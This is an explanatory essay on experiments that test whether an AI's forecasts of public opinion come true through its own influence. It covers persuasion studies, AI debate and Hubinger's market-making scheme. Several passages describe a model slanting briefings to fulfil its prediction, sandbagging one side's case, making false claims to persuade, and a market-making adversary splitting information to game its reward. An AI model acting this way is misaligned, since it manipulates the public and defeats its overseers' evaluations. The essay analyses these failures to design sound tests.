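| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A change of a few points on an agreement scale can mean a larger change in the share of people who endorse a policy. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. Two briefings could therefore, in principle, produce a 16-point difference in support, at least if one writer is trying hard to persuade.

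Most of the effect was temporary. Five to ten months later, among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The gap between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. An experiment that measures endorsement only on the day therefore measures the writer's influence at its peak. If considered endorsement is supposed to be a settled view, a second survey some months later is well worth running, and it may show that a forecast confirmed on the day was wrong about the views people later held.

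A briefing cannot reply to the reader, and its writer is supposed to be balanced. Both differences from these conversations probably reduce the gap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on the first. In its experiments, which covered 76,977 people, 707 political issues and 19 models, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show how a model's written message compares with a person's.

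*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI paragraphs expressing the same person's opinion. In the study, 1,501 people each wrote a paragraph on each of three political propositions. A model then wrote a paragraph of similar length to express the same opinion, and the person could edit it. In a later experiment, 7,996 new readers, who did not know that AI was involved, moved 1.41 points further towards the position in the AI text than towards the one in the human text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI text's advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where it had changed this little.

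This is the best available estimate for short written texts whose author is not deliberately trying to win, and it is small. A long briefing gives its writer more room to influence readers. These persuasion experiments did not record a forecast of considered endorsement, so they suggest roughly how far two writers' results may diverge, but not whether the divergence would favour a prediction.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) shows how easily a human comparison can go wrong. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. But there was only one video, and it lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could respond to what people said. On the minimum wage, a technical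 fault showed participants a blank page instead of the human advertisement, so the researchers used a human result from an earlier study, reweighted to fit their sample. The experiment shows that a chatbot can beat an existing form of campaigning, which was its purpose, but it is weak evidence that a model's arguments are better than a person's.

The models in the same study were less alike when told to persuade, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifting support by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. Models may therefore have similar effects as discussion partners but considerably different effects when they argue for a position.

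### The Habermas Machine

In the systems discussed so far, a model's prediction might influence what it writes. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground, uses its predictions to choose which text people see. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
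2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group receives the winner of this simulated election.
5. Members write criticisms, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement in the same way.

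In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group received training as a mediator and a bonus for every statement the others preferred. The others saw one statement by the AI and one by the human mediator, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, and length affected ratings. People still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

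The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Choosing drafts by useless predictions would be no better than choosing at random, so the predicted rankings must contain information about what people like. This is some evidence that the system can predict people's views, though of statements rather than policies.

The success of the reward model's chosen statements is a poor measure of the model's accuracy. If all 32 predictions contain some error, the draft with the highest prediction is likely to be one the model overrated. Selecting that draft is also meant to raise endorsement. A cleaner test would use the reward model to predict how participants will rank the human mediators' statements, which it neither generated nor selected.

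Endorsing a statement is also different from changing one's mind about the policy, since someone may approve of a well-phrased compromise and keep the same opinion. Participants' positions moved closer together after the machine mediated, but not when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that bias in the AI does not explain the shifts. To find out whether a human mediator would have led people to the same position, researchers would need to show some groups only human statements and others only the machine's. *Toward building deliberative digital media* discusses an earlier DeepMind system, whose consensus statements people preferred to human ones more than 65% of the time, and warns that simply presenting such a statement may be "leading the witness".

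### Length, facts and effort

A model's briefing and a human's usually differ in many ways besides their authors' leanings. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

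Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and s the share of the sample already collected, the next target is:

(E − sM) / (1 − s)

Suppose the model's texts should average 51 words, but they have averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The target for the rest is then (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. This makes only the average lengths equal. But an editor can check every briefing before anyone reads it, so researchers can match the lengths within each pair.

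The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 conditions in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it cannot separate their effects or establish that claims persuade people whether or not they are true. Chen and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

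Researchers have to check accuracy themselves, because readers are bad at it. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The problem gets worse when a model tries to persuade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, the most persuasive instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Automated checking is reasonably reliable, though the predicting model should not check its own briefing. GPT-4o's counts of claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, and an AI's accuracy ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84.

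Reading level matters because people can only be influenced by what they understand. Readers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. The AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weak, so a comparison with poor writers will exaggerate its influence. Readability scores can detect the most obvious differences, but it would be better to have a separate sample read each briefing and answer questions about it.

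Human effort may be the easiest of these to get wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing AI with unmotivated people makes it look better than it is. The elite debaters had three weeks' notice, around eight hours of paid research and a chance to win £1,000, while the ordinary online workers had no notice and a possible £10 bonus. The AI's lead over the online workers was nearly twice its lead over the debaters. A researcher who pays a freelancer for an hour's work on the human briefing could make the same mistake and attribute a difference to the model's influence when the freelancer's lack of research caused it.

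### Giving writers the same facts or letting them choose

Researchers can deal with these differences by giving the model and the human the same list of facts and the same word limit, so any remaining difference must come from wording, order and emphasis. Or they can give both the same task and deadline and let them find their own material.

Giving the model and the human writers the same list of facts hides any steering through the choice of facts, although it seems fairer. A model that would leave out a proposal's biggest drawback if it chose the facts itself can look harmless when the list includes that drawback.

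With enough participants, researchers can measure the effect of the choice of facts separately from the effect of the writing. The model and a person each choose a set of facts, then each writes one briefing from each set. The figures here are invented.

| | Human prose | Model's prose |
|---|---|---|
| Facts chosen by the human | 50% | 53% |
| Facts chosen by the model | 62% | 66% |

The total difference here is again 16 points. Switching to the model's facts adds 12 or 13 points, depending on who writes the briefing, and switching to its prose adds 3 or 4. The researchers should therefore examine the two sets of facts more closely than the prose.

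Adjusting for the number of facts after the experiment answers a different question. In the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaded people more than human persuaders did, probably in large part because it made more claims. The difference became small and statistically insignificant after adjusting for the number of claims, but this does not mean the AI had no greater influence.

The main comparison should let the writers choose their own facts, because a model that briefs the public will do the same. A common word limit still makes sense, since readers have the same amount of time whichever briefing they get. The matched versions help identify where a difference comes from.

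### Why one briefing from each author is not enough

If a thousand people read one human briefing and another thousand read one model briefing, the experiment compares those two texts precisely but their authors much less precisely, because each text has chance features that every reader in its group sees.

Suppose that support after reading varies with a standard deviation of about 4 points across briefings by equally capable writers, and by the same amount across repeated drafts by the model. The difference between one briefing of each kind then has a standard error of 5.7 points, even with an unlimited number of readers. With ten of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. Once a study has enough readers, researchers therefore gain more precision by commissioning another briefing than by recruiting more readers.

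It is uncertain how much human writers vary. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, and none of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded it. People within the same class typically differed by less than a point in underlying ability. That suggests a modest number of writers would be enough, but these figures are averages over many conversations in which the persuader had to argue for a fixed position. Writers of a balanced briefing also decide how much weight to give each side, so their results on a single question could vary much more.

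The same applies to the model's instructions. GPT-5's effect under one prompt was almost twice its effect under another, so a result from a single prompt may not hold for others. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation in their 2025 experiments. A briefing experiment can use several reasonable prompts and a few drafts from each. Researchers should draw these drafts at random, because picking the best one adds human editorial judgment to the model's work.

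Collecting more drafts from one model does not make the results apply to other models. Röttger and colleagues asked readers to judge paragraphs on 29 qualities, and AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than human ones on 22 of them. Twenty drafts with the same leaning will give a precise estimate of that leaning, which is what an experiment about that model needs. To make a claim about language models in general, researchers also have to sample different models.

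### Human authors also steer

One objection is that human writers also choose what to include and emphasise, so their readers' answers are no more authentic than those of the model's readers. Hewitt and colleagues concede that even the experts who curate briefings for deliberative polls cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". A foresight error of 20 points might then reflect only a difference in slant between the model's briefing and one journalist's.

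The objection is right about any single briefing, but it is much weaker against several authors who worked separately and did not know the forecast. Suppose endorsement is 47%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 53% among readers of five human briefings, and 66% among readers of the model's briefing. The writers presumably made different choices, yet the results hardly changed, and the model's result is 13 points above the highest of them. Suppose instead that the five human results are 38%, 44%, 50%, 55% and 63%. The average is still 50%, so the foresight error for a forecast of 70% is the same. But the model's result is only 3 points above the highest human result, and what people endorse after reading evidently depends a great deal on the writer, so a forecaster who understood the question would have given a wide range.

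The argument only works if the writers are independent, which is getting harder to ensure. Someone asked to write a briefing today may well ask a language model for a draft. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, people changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, even though they were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. A human briefing written this way would mostly be the work of a model, perhaps the same one that made the forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of their human conversations. A writer who works at home for several days needs closer supervision, or at least has to hand over notes and earlier drafts.

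Writers can also share a leaning even if they never communicate. Five policy journalists may read the same newspapers, rely on the same government report and miss the same study. If their briefings agreed, one author's quirks could not explain it, but the profession's shared assumptions could. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting writers with different politics and backgrounds and by asking them to list their sources, which at least shows whether the briefings rely on the same evidence.

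## Briefings written by opposing parties

Several human writers can overlook the same things, especially if they share a profession. Commissioning briefings from people who want opposite outcomes can reduce that risk, because each side has a reason to look for what the other leaves out. Courts apply the same principle when they require a judge to hear both parties before deciding.

One option is to have every participant read a briefing from each opposing party, so that the parties replace the independent human writer. Researchers then score the model's sealed prediction against the views participants endorse after reading both.

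If each participant reads only one party's briefing, chosen at random, the difference between the two groups' views shows how much people's views on the question depend on what they happen to read. This difference is little evidence of how well the model forecasts, but a model can persuade people to adopt the view it predicted only where their views depend on what they read.

Researchers can also test the prediction by showing it to an opponent and asking them to write the briefing most likely to prove it wrong.

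### Briefing spread

Briefing spread is the difference in endorsement between people who read the strongest case for a proposal and people who read the strongest case against it. Suppose researchers randomly divide participants into three groups and get these results.

| Briefing | Endorse the proposal | Error of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Case for | 72% | 2 points |
| Both cases | 58% | 12 points |
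| Case against | 41% | 29 points |

The spread is 31 points (72 − 41). A model that predicted 70% and wrote a briefing much like the case for would seem accurate to within 2 points, and so would another model that predicted 43% and wrote one much like the case against. If both forecasts can look right, there is not much of a settled view for either model to predict.

The spread also gives a minimum for how many people have unsettled views. Let a be the share who would endorse the proposal only after reading the case for, and b the share who would endorse it only after reading the case against (perhaps because the arguments annoyed them). Everyone else gives the same answer either way, so the spread equals a − b, and a must be at least 31%. If b is zero, 41% would endorse the proposal whichever case they read, 28% would reject it either way, and 31% would agree with whichever case they read.

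If endorsement had instead been 60% after the case for and 57% after the case against, a model's correct prediction of 59% would mostly reflect accurate forecasting rather than influence, since advocates on opposite sides could hardly change anyone's view. That reasoning assumes that the model is no more persuasive than the advocates. The measured gap is a minimum estimate of how far people can be swayed, because better advocates might widen it. A small gap can also mean that the briefings were dull or that people skimmed them, so researchers should ask participants a few questions about the content.

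With 500 people in each group, the 31-point spread has a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 37. Researchers who try ten drafts on each side and keep the two with the most extreme results will overstate the spread, because those results are partly due to chance. They should measure it again with new readers.

The result among people who read both cases can be stable even when the spread is large. To check, researchers can recruit several pairs of opposing writers. If the pairs produce 57%, 58% and 60%, people reach much the same conclusion whoever writes the briefings, and a model may be able to predict it. If they produce 45%, 58% and 69%, the result depends on the writers, and a forecast of 58% that matched one pair's result was partly lucky.

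### When political arguments compete

Political scientists have studied this with frames, short statements that stress one consideration. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether to allow a hate group to hold a political rally. When the question opened with the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it opened with the risk of violence.

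Sniderman and Theriault thought that experiments presenting only one frame exaggerate how easily opinion moves, because people in real political arguments usually hear both sides. They therefore gave some people both frames, and those people's answers followed their own values more closely than the answers of people who had heard only one. If that holds generally, a forecaster who knows people's values could predict their views after they hear both cases, even on a question with a very large spread.

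Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) give a reason for doubt in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They used earlier ratings to pick a strong and a weak argument on each side of a proposal to limit urban growth. The strong argument for it was protecting open space, and the strong argument against it was the economic cost. When people heard both strong arguments, the effects largely cancelled out. When they heard a strong argument and an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, even if they heard the weak one twice. Weak arguments sometimes backfired. Strength here meant how persuasive people found an argument, not whether it was sound.

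The two results may be compatible. Free speech and public safety are both weighty considerations, so Sniderman and Theriault may have tested arguments of similar strength. Hearing both sides may bring people's views back in line with their values mainly under that condition. If one side's briefing is weak, reading both could be little better than reading one.

Experiments on free trade provide an example of a lopsided contest. The online appendix to *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, reports effects on support for free trade in two samples, one from GfK, a survey company, and one from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

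| | GfK | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive frame | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Negative frame | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Both frames | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Expert treatment | +0.08 | +0.12 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03. The positive frame did not increase support for free trade, and people who saw both frames supported it about as much as those who saw only the negative frame. The spread was 0.13 in the GfK sample and 0.09 on MTurk.

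The positive frame was not the best available case, though, because the expert treatment raised support in both samples. If the expert treatment had served as the case for free trade, the spread would have been 0.22 in one sample and 0.25 in the other. Researchers who accept a weak argument as one side's best will make opinion look more settled than it is.

In a second set of estimates, apparently from a later survey, the gap between the positive and negative frames is only about 0.02 in both samples. Differences caused by opposing briefings may therefore shrink a lot once people have had time to forget the text.

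### The Shin-Kori booklet

The 2017 deliberation on South Korea's Shin-Kori reactors gave every participant both sides' arguments. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), pro- and anti-nuclear organisations both prepared the briefing materials. This makes the panel's result a better benchmark for a predictor than it would have been if participants had been briefed only with a single ministry's booklet.

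Because everyone received both sides' material, nobody can tell from the result how large the briefing spread was. Measuring it would have been fairly easy. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, records that the organisers drew the 500 participants at random from 5,981 people who had expressed interest, which left more than 5,000 willing people. Three more groups of 500 could have read the material at home, with one group reading the first camp's, another the second camp's, and the third both. Comparing these groups would have shown how much the text mattered without the panel's expert lectures and group discussions.

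A booklet written by rival camps needs rules about length, order and who replies last, and each of these can favour one side. If the camps have to agree on a single text, each will press to remove the arguments that most weaken its case, and readers may lose the best arguments on both sides. Separate chapters of equal length, each followed by a short reply from the other camp, avoid this. For research purposes, the organisers should also publish who wrote each passage and what the other camp objected to.

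### AI debaters and human judges

AI safety researchers study debate between models as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true or false, and could cite reference sources. The debate lasted three rounds, and after each pair of arguments a human judge could question either debater. Other judges had a single GPT-4o "consultant", which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. Before and after the debate or consultation, all the judges said whether they thought the claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

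The debates helped people assess factual claims, and the researchers could mark each verdict right or wrong. Nobody can mark support for a policy that way. Someone whose support rises from 40 to 70 during a debate may have learned something, or may have been persuaded without learning anything.

The design would carry over well if judges rated their support for a proposal instead. Judges in a debate would read both sides, while judges with a consultant would read only one. The briefing spread would be the difference in support between judges whose consultant argued for the proposal and those whose consultant argued against it. Ratings from before the conversation would provide the no-change forecast. But because judges ask their own questions, each reads a slightly different text, so the results would describe the debaters' average behaviour rather than any particular briefing.

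*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measures correctness. Its debaters defend opposing statements for three rounds within a word limit, and a judge decides which statement is correct. Debate led people to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker models. This is another reason not to assume that people will react to opposing briefings as cheap simulated readers do.

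The debaters' instructions forbid them to concede. This makes sense in a game with a winner, but the parties to a briefing should be free to concede facts. If the opponents of a reactor accept the official cost estimate, readers have more reason to trust it than if only one side had endorsed it.

### An opponent who knows the prediction

Earlier designs hid the forecast from the briefing's writer. A writer who is asked to attack the forecast has to see it, so researchers should test these briefings on separate participants and leave the results out of the foresight score.

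Suppose the opponent can write anything from the case for to the case against in the earlier example, and so can move endorsement anywhere between 41% and 72%. If the forecast is 70%, the opponent writes the case against, endorsement falls to 41%, and the forecast misses by 29 points. If the forecast is 58%, the level of endorsement after people read both cases, the same briefing produces a miss of 17 points. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 56.5%, halfway between the extremes, which misses by 15.5 points at either one.

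A model trained on this score would therefore learn to find the middle of the range, which may not be where people end up after hearing both sides. Still, if a capable opponent tries hard to change readers' minds and endorsement stays within 3 points of the forecast, that is strong evidence that the view is settled and that the model predicted it. If endorsement moves further than that, the forecast may have been poor, or the readers may have heard only one side of a difficult question.

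### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a procedure that uses two models and a person and lets the argument continue after the first attack.

1. One model predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of the procedure.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes something intended to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
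3. The first model takes the new argument into account and predicts again.
4. The two repeat this until the predictions stop changing.
5. The person considers all the arguments and gives a final answer, which is used to score the predictions.

For a yes-or-no question, the predictor does well if its predictions are close to the person's final estimate, and the adversary does well if its argument greatly changes the next prediction. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Ideally, the predictor could then immediately predict what the person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments.

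The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if the answer is yes costs p dollars, and a trader knows an argument that will move the probability of yes to q. If q is higher than p, the trader's expected profit is (q − p)/p for each dollar spent on "yes" shares. If q is lower, it is (p − q)/(1 − p) for each dollar spent on "no" shares. At a price of 60 cents, the trader expects to earn 33 cents per dollar from an argument that raises the probability to 0.80, and 50 cents per dollar from one that lowers it to 0.40. The trader can profit this way from any argument that the price does not already reflect. A stable price therefore suggests that no such argument is left, even if some arguments have not been made aloud.

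For a panel, the predictions might run 70%, 52%, 61%, 57%, 58%, 58%. At that point, this adversary would have failed to find one more argument that changed the prediction. That is a much more demanding standard than agreement after a single briefing. But a more capable adversary might have found another argument, and two arguments might have an effect only in combination. The predictions could also settle when real people's views would still change. Researchers can check for this by giving some real participants the accumulated arguments and others the same arguments plus a new one.

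The discussion beneath Hubinger's post raises several ways the procedure could fail. The predictions may never settle, because the adversary has a reason to switch arguments each time the predictor gets close to the answer. This is like a large briefing spread, except that the variation occurs over time. If something could always change people's minds again, there is no final view for the procedure to find.

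The predictions can also stabilize without anyone having reflected on anything. One commenter imagines an opening argument that greatly changes the person's view and also convinces them to ignore everything that follows. Another gives the example of a message telling the person to run out of the room. In both cases, the predictions are stable because nothing the adversary writes afterwards has any effect. A briefing that persuades readers not to trust the other side could have a milder form of the same effect.

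Stopping after a fixed number of rounds causes a different problem. A commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" After ten rounds, the answer might mostly reflect that person's background. Hubinger intends the procedure to run until the predictions converge, but says he cannot tell how a trained model would treat a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

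Hubinger's scheme also needs an adversary that optimizes only for its next step. He compares the scheme to an older idea of Katja Grace's, in which you pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually concluded that Grace's idea was untenable, because the liar would earn the most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger's adversary could do the same. Suppose a person who can see one coin at a time estimates how many of 100 coins landed heads, counting each unseen coin as half. Each coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by half a point, so revealing them one by one brings a small reward every round. If the adversary always revealed everything, the predictor would learn to give the right total from the start, and the adversary would get no reward. Hubinger replied that an adversary that takes this into account is not short-sighted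 in the sense he requires.

The predictor must also not try to make its predictions come true. Hubinger wants it to behave like the counterfactual oracle described earlier, which gains nothing from influencing people. In the discussion, however, he suggests letting the adversary quote the predictor's answers to other questions, to shorten arguments on complicated subjects. This would be a mistake in a test of foresight, because participants would be reading the predictor's own output.

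*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. It describes models trading claims according to their beliefs until the price reflects their collective confidence. Researchers would still need separate evidence that this price predicts what people endorse.

### Unequal skill and false claims

Advocates differ widely in ability. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached elite debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary online workers. A party that can afford better advocates may therefore win when it would otherwise have lost. Giving each side the same budget and deadline, and several writers, helps reduce this advantage.

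A control group that reads something unrelated can show whether one briefing moves readers more than the other. In the earlier example, if 55% of that group endorse the proposal, the case for it added 17 points and the case against it took away 14, so the two are fairly evenly matched. If the figures were 17 and 2, the opponents either wrote badly or had little to say. To tell these apart, researchers can have the same writers argue for some proposals and against others. A writer who moves readers further, whichever side they argue, is more skilled. However, people who sincerely hold a view often know its best arguments, which a hired writer might miss.

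False claims do the most damage when people read only one side, because no opponent corrects them. An independent fact-checker should therefore review both texts before participants read them. If correcting the errors reduces the spread from 31 points to 19, then 12 points depended on false claims, and the remaining 19 reflect how people respond to accurate but one-sided information.

When participants read both cases, each side can reply to the other's draft. Hubinger's market making goes further by keeping each earlier version of the adversary available for questioning. Exposing one of its own earlier lies should change the prediction a lot and so earn the adversary a reward, which should teach it not to lie. This works only if the questioning uncovers the lie and the person believes the correction. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may remain more convincing than any true ones.

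### More than two sides

Many questions have more than two serious answers. A town choosing between a tram, more buses and no change could ask supporters and opponents of the tram to write briefings, but no one would argue for more buses. A model that chose which two sides to include could steer the outcome before either side wrote its briefing.

With three parties, researchers can calculate a spread for each option, which is the difference between its highest and lowest support across the briefings. If 50% choose the tram after reading its supporters' case, 28% after the case for buses and 30% after the case for no change, the tram's spread is 22 points. Market making handles multiple options more naturally, because the predictor gives probabilities for all the answers a person might write and the adversary can argue for any of them. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over a two-sided debate,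 which covers only the two most convincing positions.

### One model on both sides

If the model that makes the prediction also writes both briefings, it can make its forecast come true by writing one case slightly better than the other. Using one writer for both therefore doesn't guarantee equal skill, and each text will look like honest advocacy. To detect this, researchers can pair each of the model's briefings with one by a human advocate. Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone reads a case for and a case against, and the model has predicted 70%.

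| | Human case against | Model's case against |
|---|---|---|
| Human case for | 58% | 63% |
| Model's case for | 60% | 66% |

Using the model for both sides raises endorsement by 8 points, which closes two thirds of the 12-point gap between the forecast and the result with human advocates. Of that rise, 5 or 6 points come from the model arguing less effectively against the proposal than the human advocate does, and 2 or 3 points come from it arguing more effectively in favor. Checking only the supporting briefing for slant would therefore miss most of the effect.

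Using separate copies of the model and hiding the forecast from both prevents deliberate coordination, but the copies still have the same knowledge. If the model has no information about a study that weakens the case for the tram, neither briefing will mention it.

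## Information sources the model did not supply

A resident who looks up the tram in a library, or questions a transport engineer, may find that study whether or not the model has information about it. Instead of commissioning a briefing, researchers can use a held-out source, which is information that the predictor neither wrote nor selected. They seal the model's forecast, let participants inform themselves from the source, and measure what the participants endorse. The source could be a file of articles compiled by a librarian, an evening with live experts, the participants' own web searches, or evidence that appeared after the model's training. The researchers then use this group's endorsement in place of Y(h) and calculate the foresight error and self-confirmation slope as before.

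### Three levels of separation

Suppose the town's newspapers have printed 40 articles about the tram, half of them favourable, and the model picks six for participants to read. Because the model did not write the articles, its wording can't be the reason its forecast comes true, but its selection can. Five favourable articles and one feeble critical one would push readers towards a forecast of high support, much as a slanted briefing would. A chatbot that searches the web and hands over links is separated from its sources only in this weak sense.

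If a librarian who has not seen the forecast picks the six articles, the model does not influence what people read. Accurate sealed forecasts over many such questions show that the model can predict how people respond to material of this kind. But the model may have been trained on the same articles, and on polls from other towns that debated trams. It can legitimately base a forecast on how those debates went, but the accuracy of such a forecast is weak evidence that the model could predict reactions to a consideration nobody has raised before.

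The strictest test uses information the model could not have had, such as a trial line's passenger numbers, which the town publishes a month after the researchers seal the forecast. If relevant results might already be online, the model must not have web access while forecasting. A correct forecast means either that the model predicted the evidence or that the evidence had little effect on people's views.

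Conditional forecasts can separate a model's errors about the residents from its uncertainty about the evidence. Suppose the model predicts 62% endorsement if the trial line carries more than 5,000 passengers a day and 45% if it carries fewer, and gives each result a 50% chance. Its best single forecast would be 53.5%, which would miss by 8.5 points either way even if both conditional forecasts were exactly right. Scoring only the forecast for the result that occurred removes this error. A model that gives nearly the same figure for both results is predicting that the evidence will make little difference, and the researchers can check that too.

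The strictest level also rules out remembered outcomes, whose effect on a model's score is hard to measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already public. On 27% of them, all three models were nearly certain and correct, which suggested that they remembered the answers. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% scores. This change probably overstates the effect of memory, because removing any forecaster's most confident successes worsens their score, and some of the removed questions may have been easy. The site's human forecasters also did slightly worse on the remaining questions.

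### A chatbot compared with a search engine

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this design, though without a forecast. The researchers randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political issues with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), and the other two served as a comparison. Before and after the research, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements, and with progressive and conservative opinions.

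The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals. The units are those of the statistical model, not points on the seven-point scale.

| | Effect of researching a topic | Chatbot compared with search |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (true against false statements) | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Views (progressive against conservative) | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |

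Both groups learned something, and both moved in a progressive direction by about the same amount. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible. They argue that their conclusion is supported because the interval for knowledge contains that whole range, but to show that two methods are equivalent, the interval has to fit inside the range. The best estimate is close to zero, but the data are also compatible with a difference in knowledge half as large as the effect of doing the research at all, and with a difference in views about 70% as large.

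The knowledge questions have an answer key, though parts of it are debatable. For example, it marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some scientists have claimed this. The opinion questions, which are the ones that matter for considered endorsement, have no key. On average, people who used the chatbots ended up with views similar to those of people who used a search engine. But opposite shifts could cancel out in this average if a chatbot made people more progressive about climate and less progressive about immigration, so a test of forecasts has to compare the groups one proposal at a time.

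In a separate trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or flatter its users made no clear difference to their knowledge (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). This result offers limited reassurance because the persuasive version had to stick to true information. The researchers also randomly chose which side it argued for, so opposing effects would cancel out in any average measure of progressive versus conservative views.

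In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT, Google Search and no assistance in two American survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. Chatbot users learned more than people without help. They were about as confident in what they learned as Google users, though ChatGPT improved their comprehension. The experiments tested learning, so they provide little evidence about endorsement.

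### Search results that a model has summarised

Luettgau and colleagues concede that most search engines now add AI-generated summaries, so a group that searches the web may no longer be free of AI. Google uses a version of its Gemini model to write its summaries, called AI Overviews. If Gemini is also the predictor, people who search with Google may read the predictor's own text, in which case the source is no longer held out.

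How often Google shows an AI overview depends on what people type. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and markedly lower for politically sensitive topics. A participant who types "should the town build a tram?" is therefore more likely to see an overview than one who types "tram route". Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so an overview can change which sources a participant is shown as well as summarise them.

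A summary can change opinions without adding any information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 Americans looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

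On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary did, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summary of harms also moved views on restricting the product, the measure closest to endorsing a policy, 0.34 points towards restriction, but the summary of benefits had no significant effect on those views. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but did not detectably strengthen its effect on policy views.

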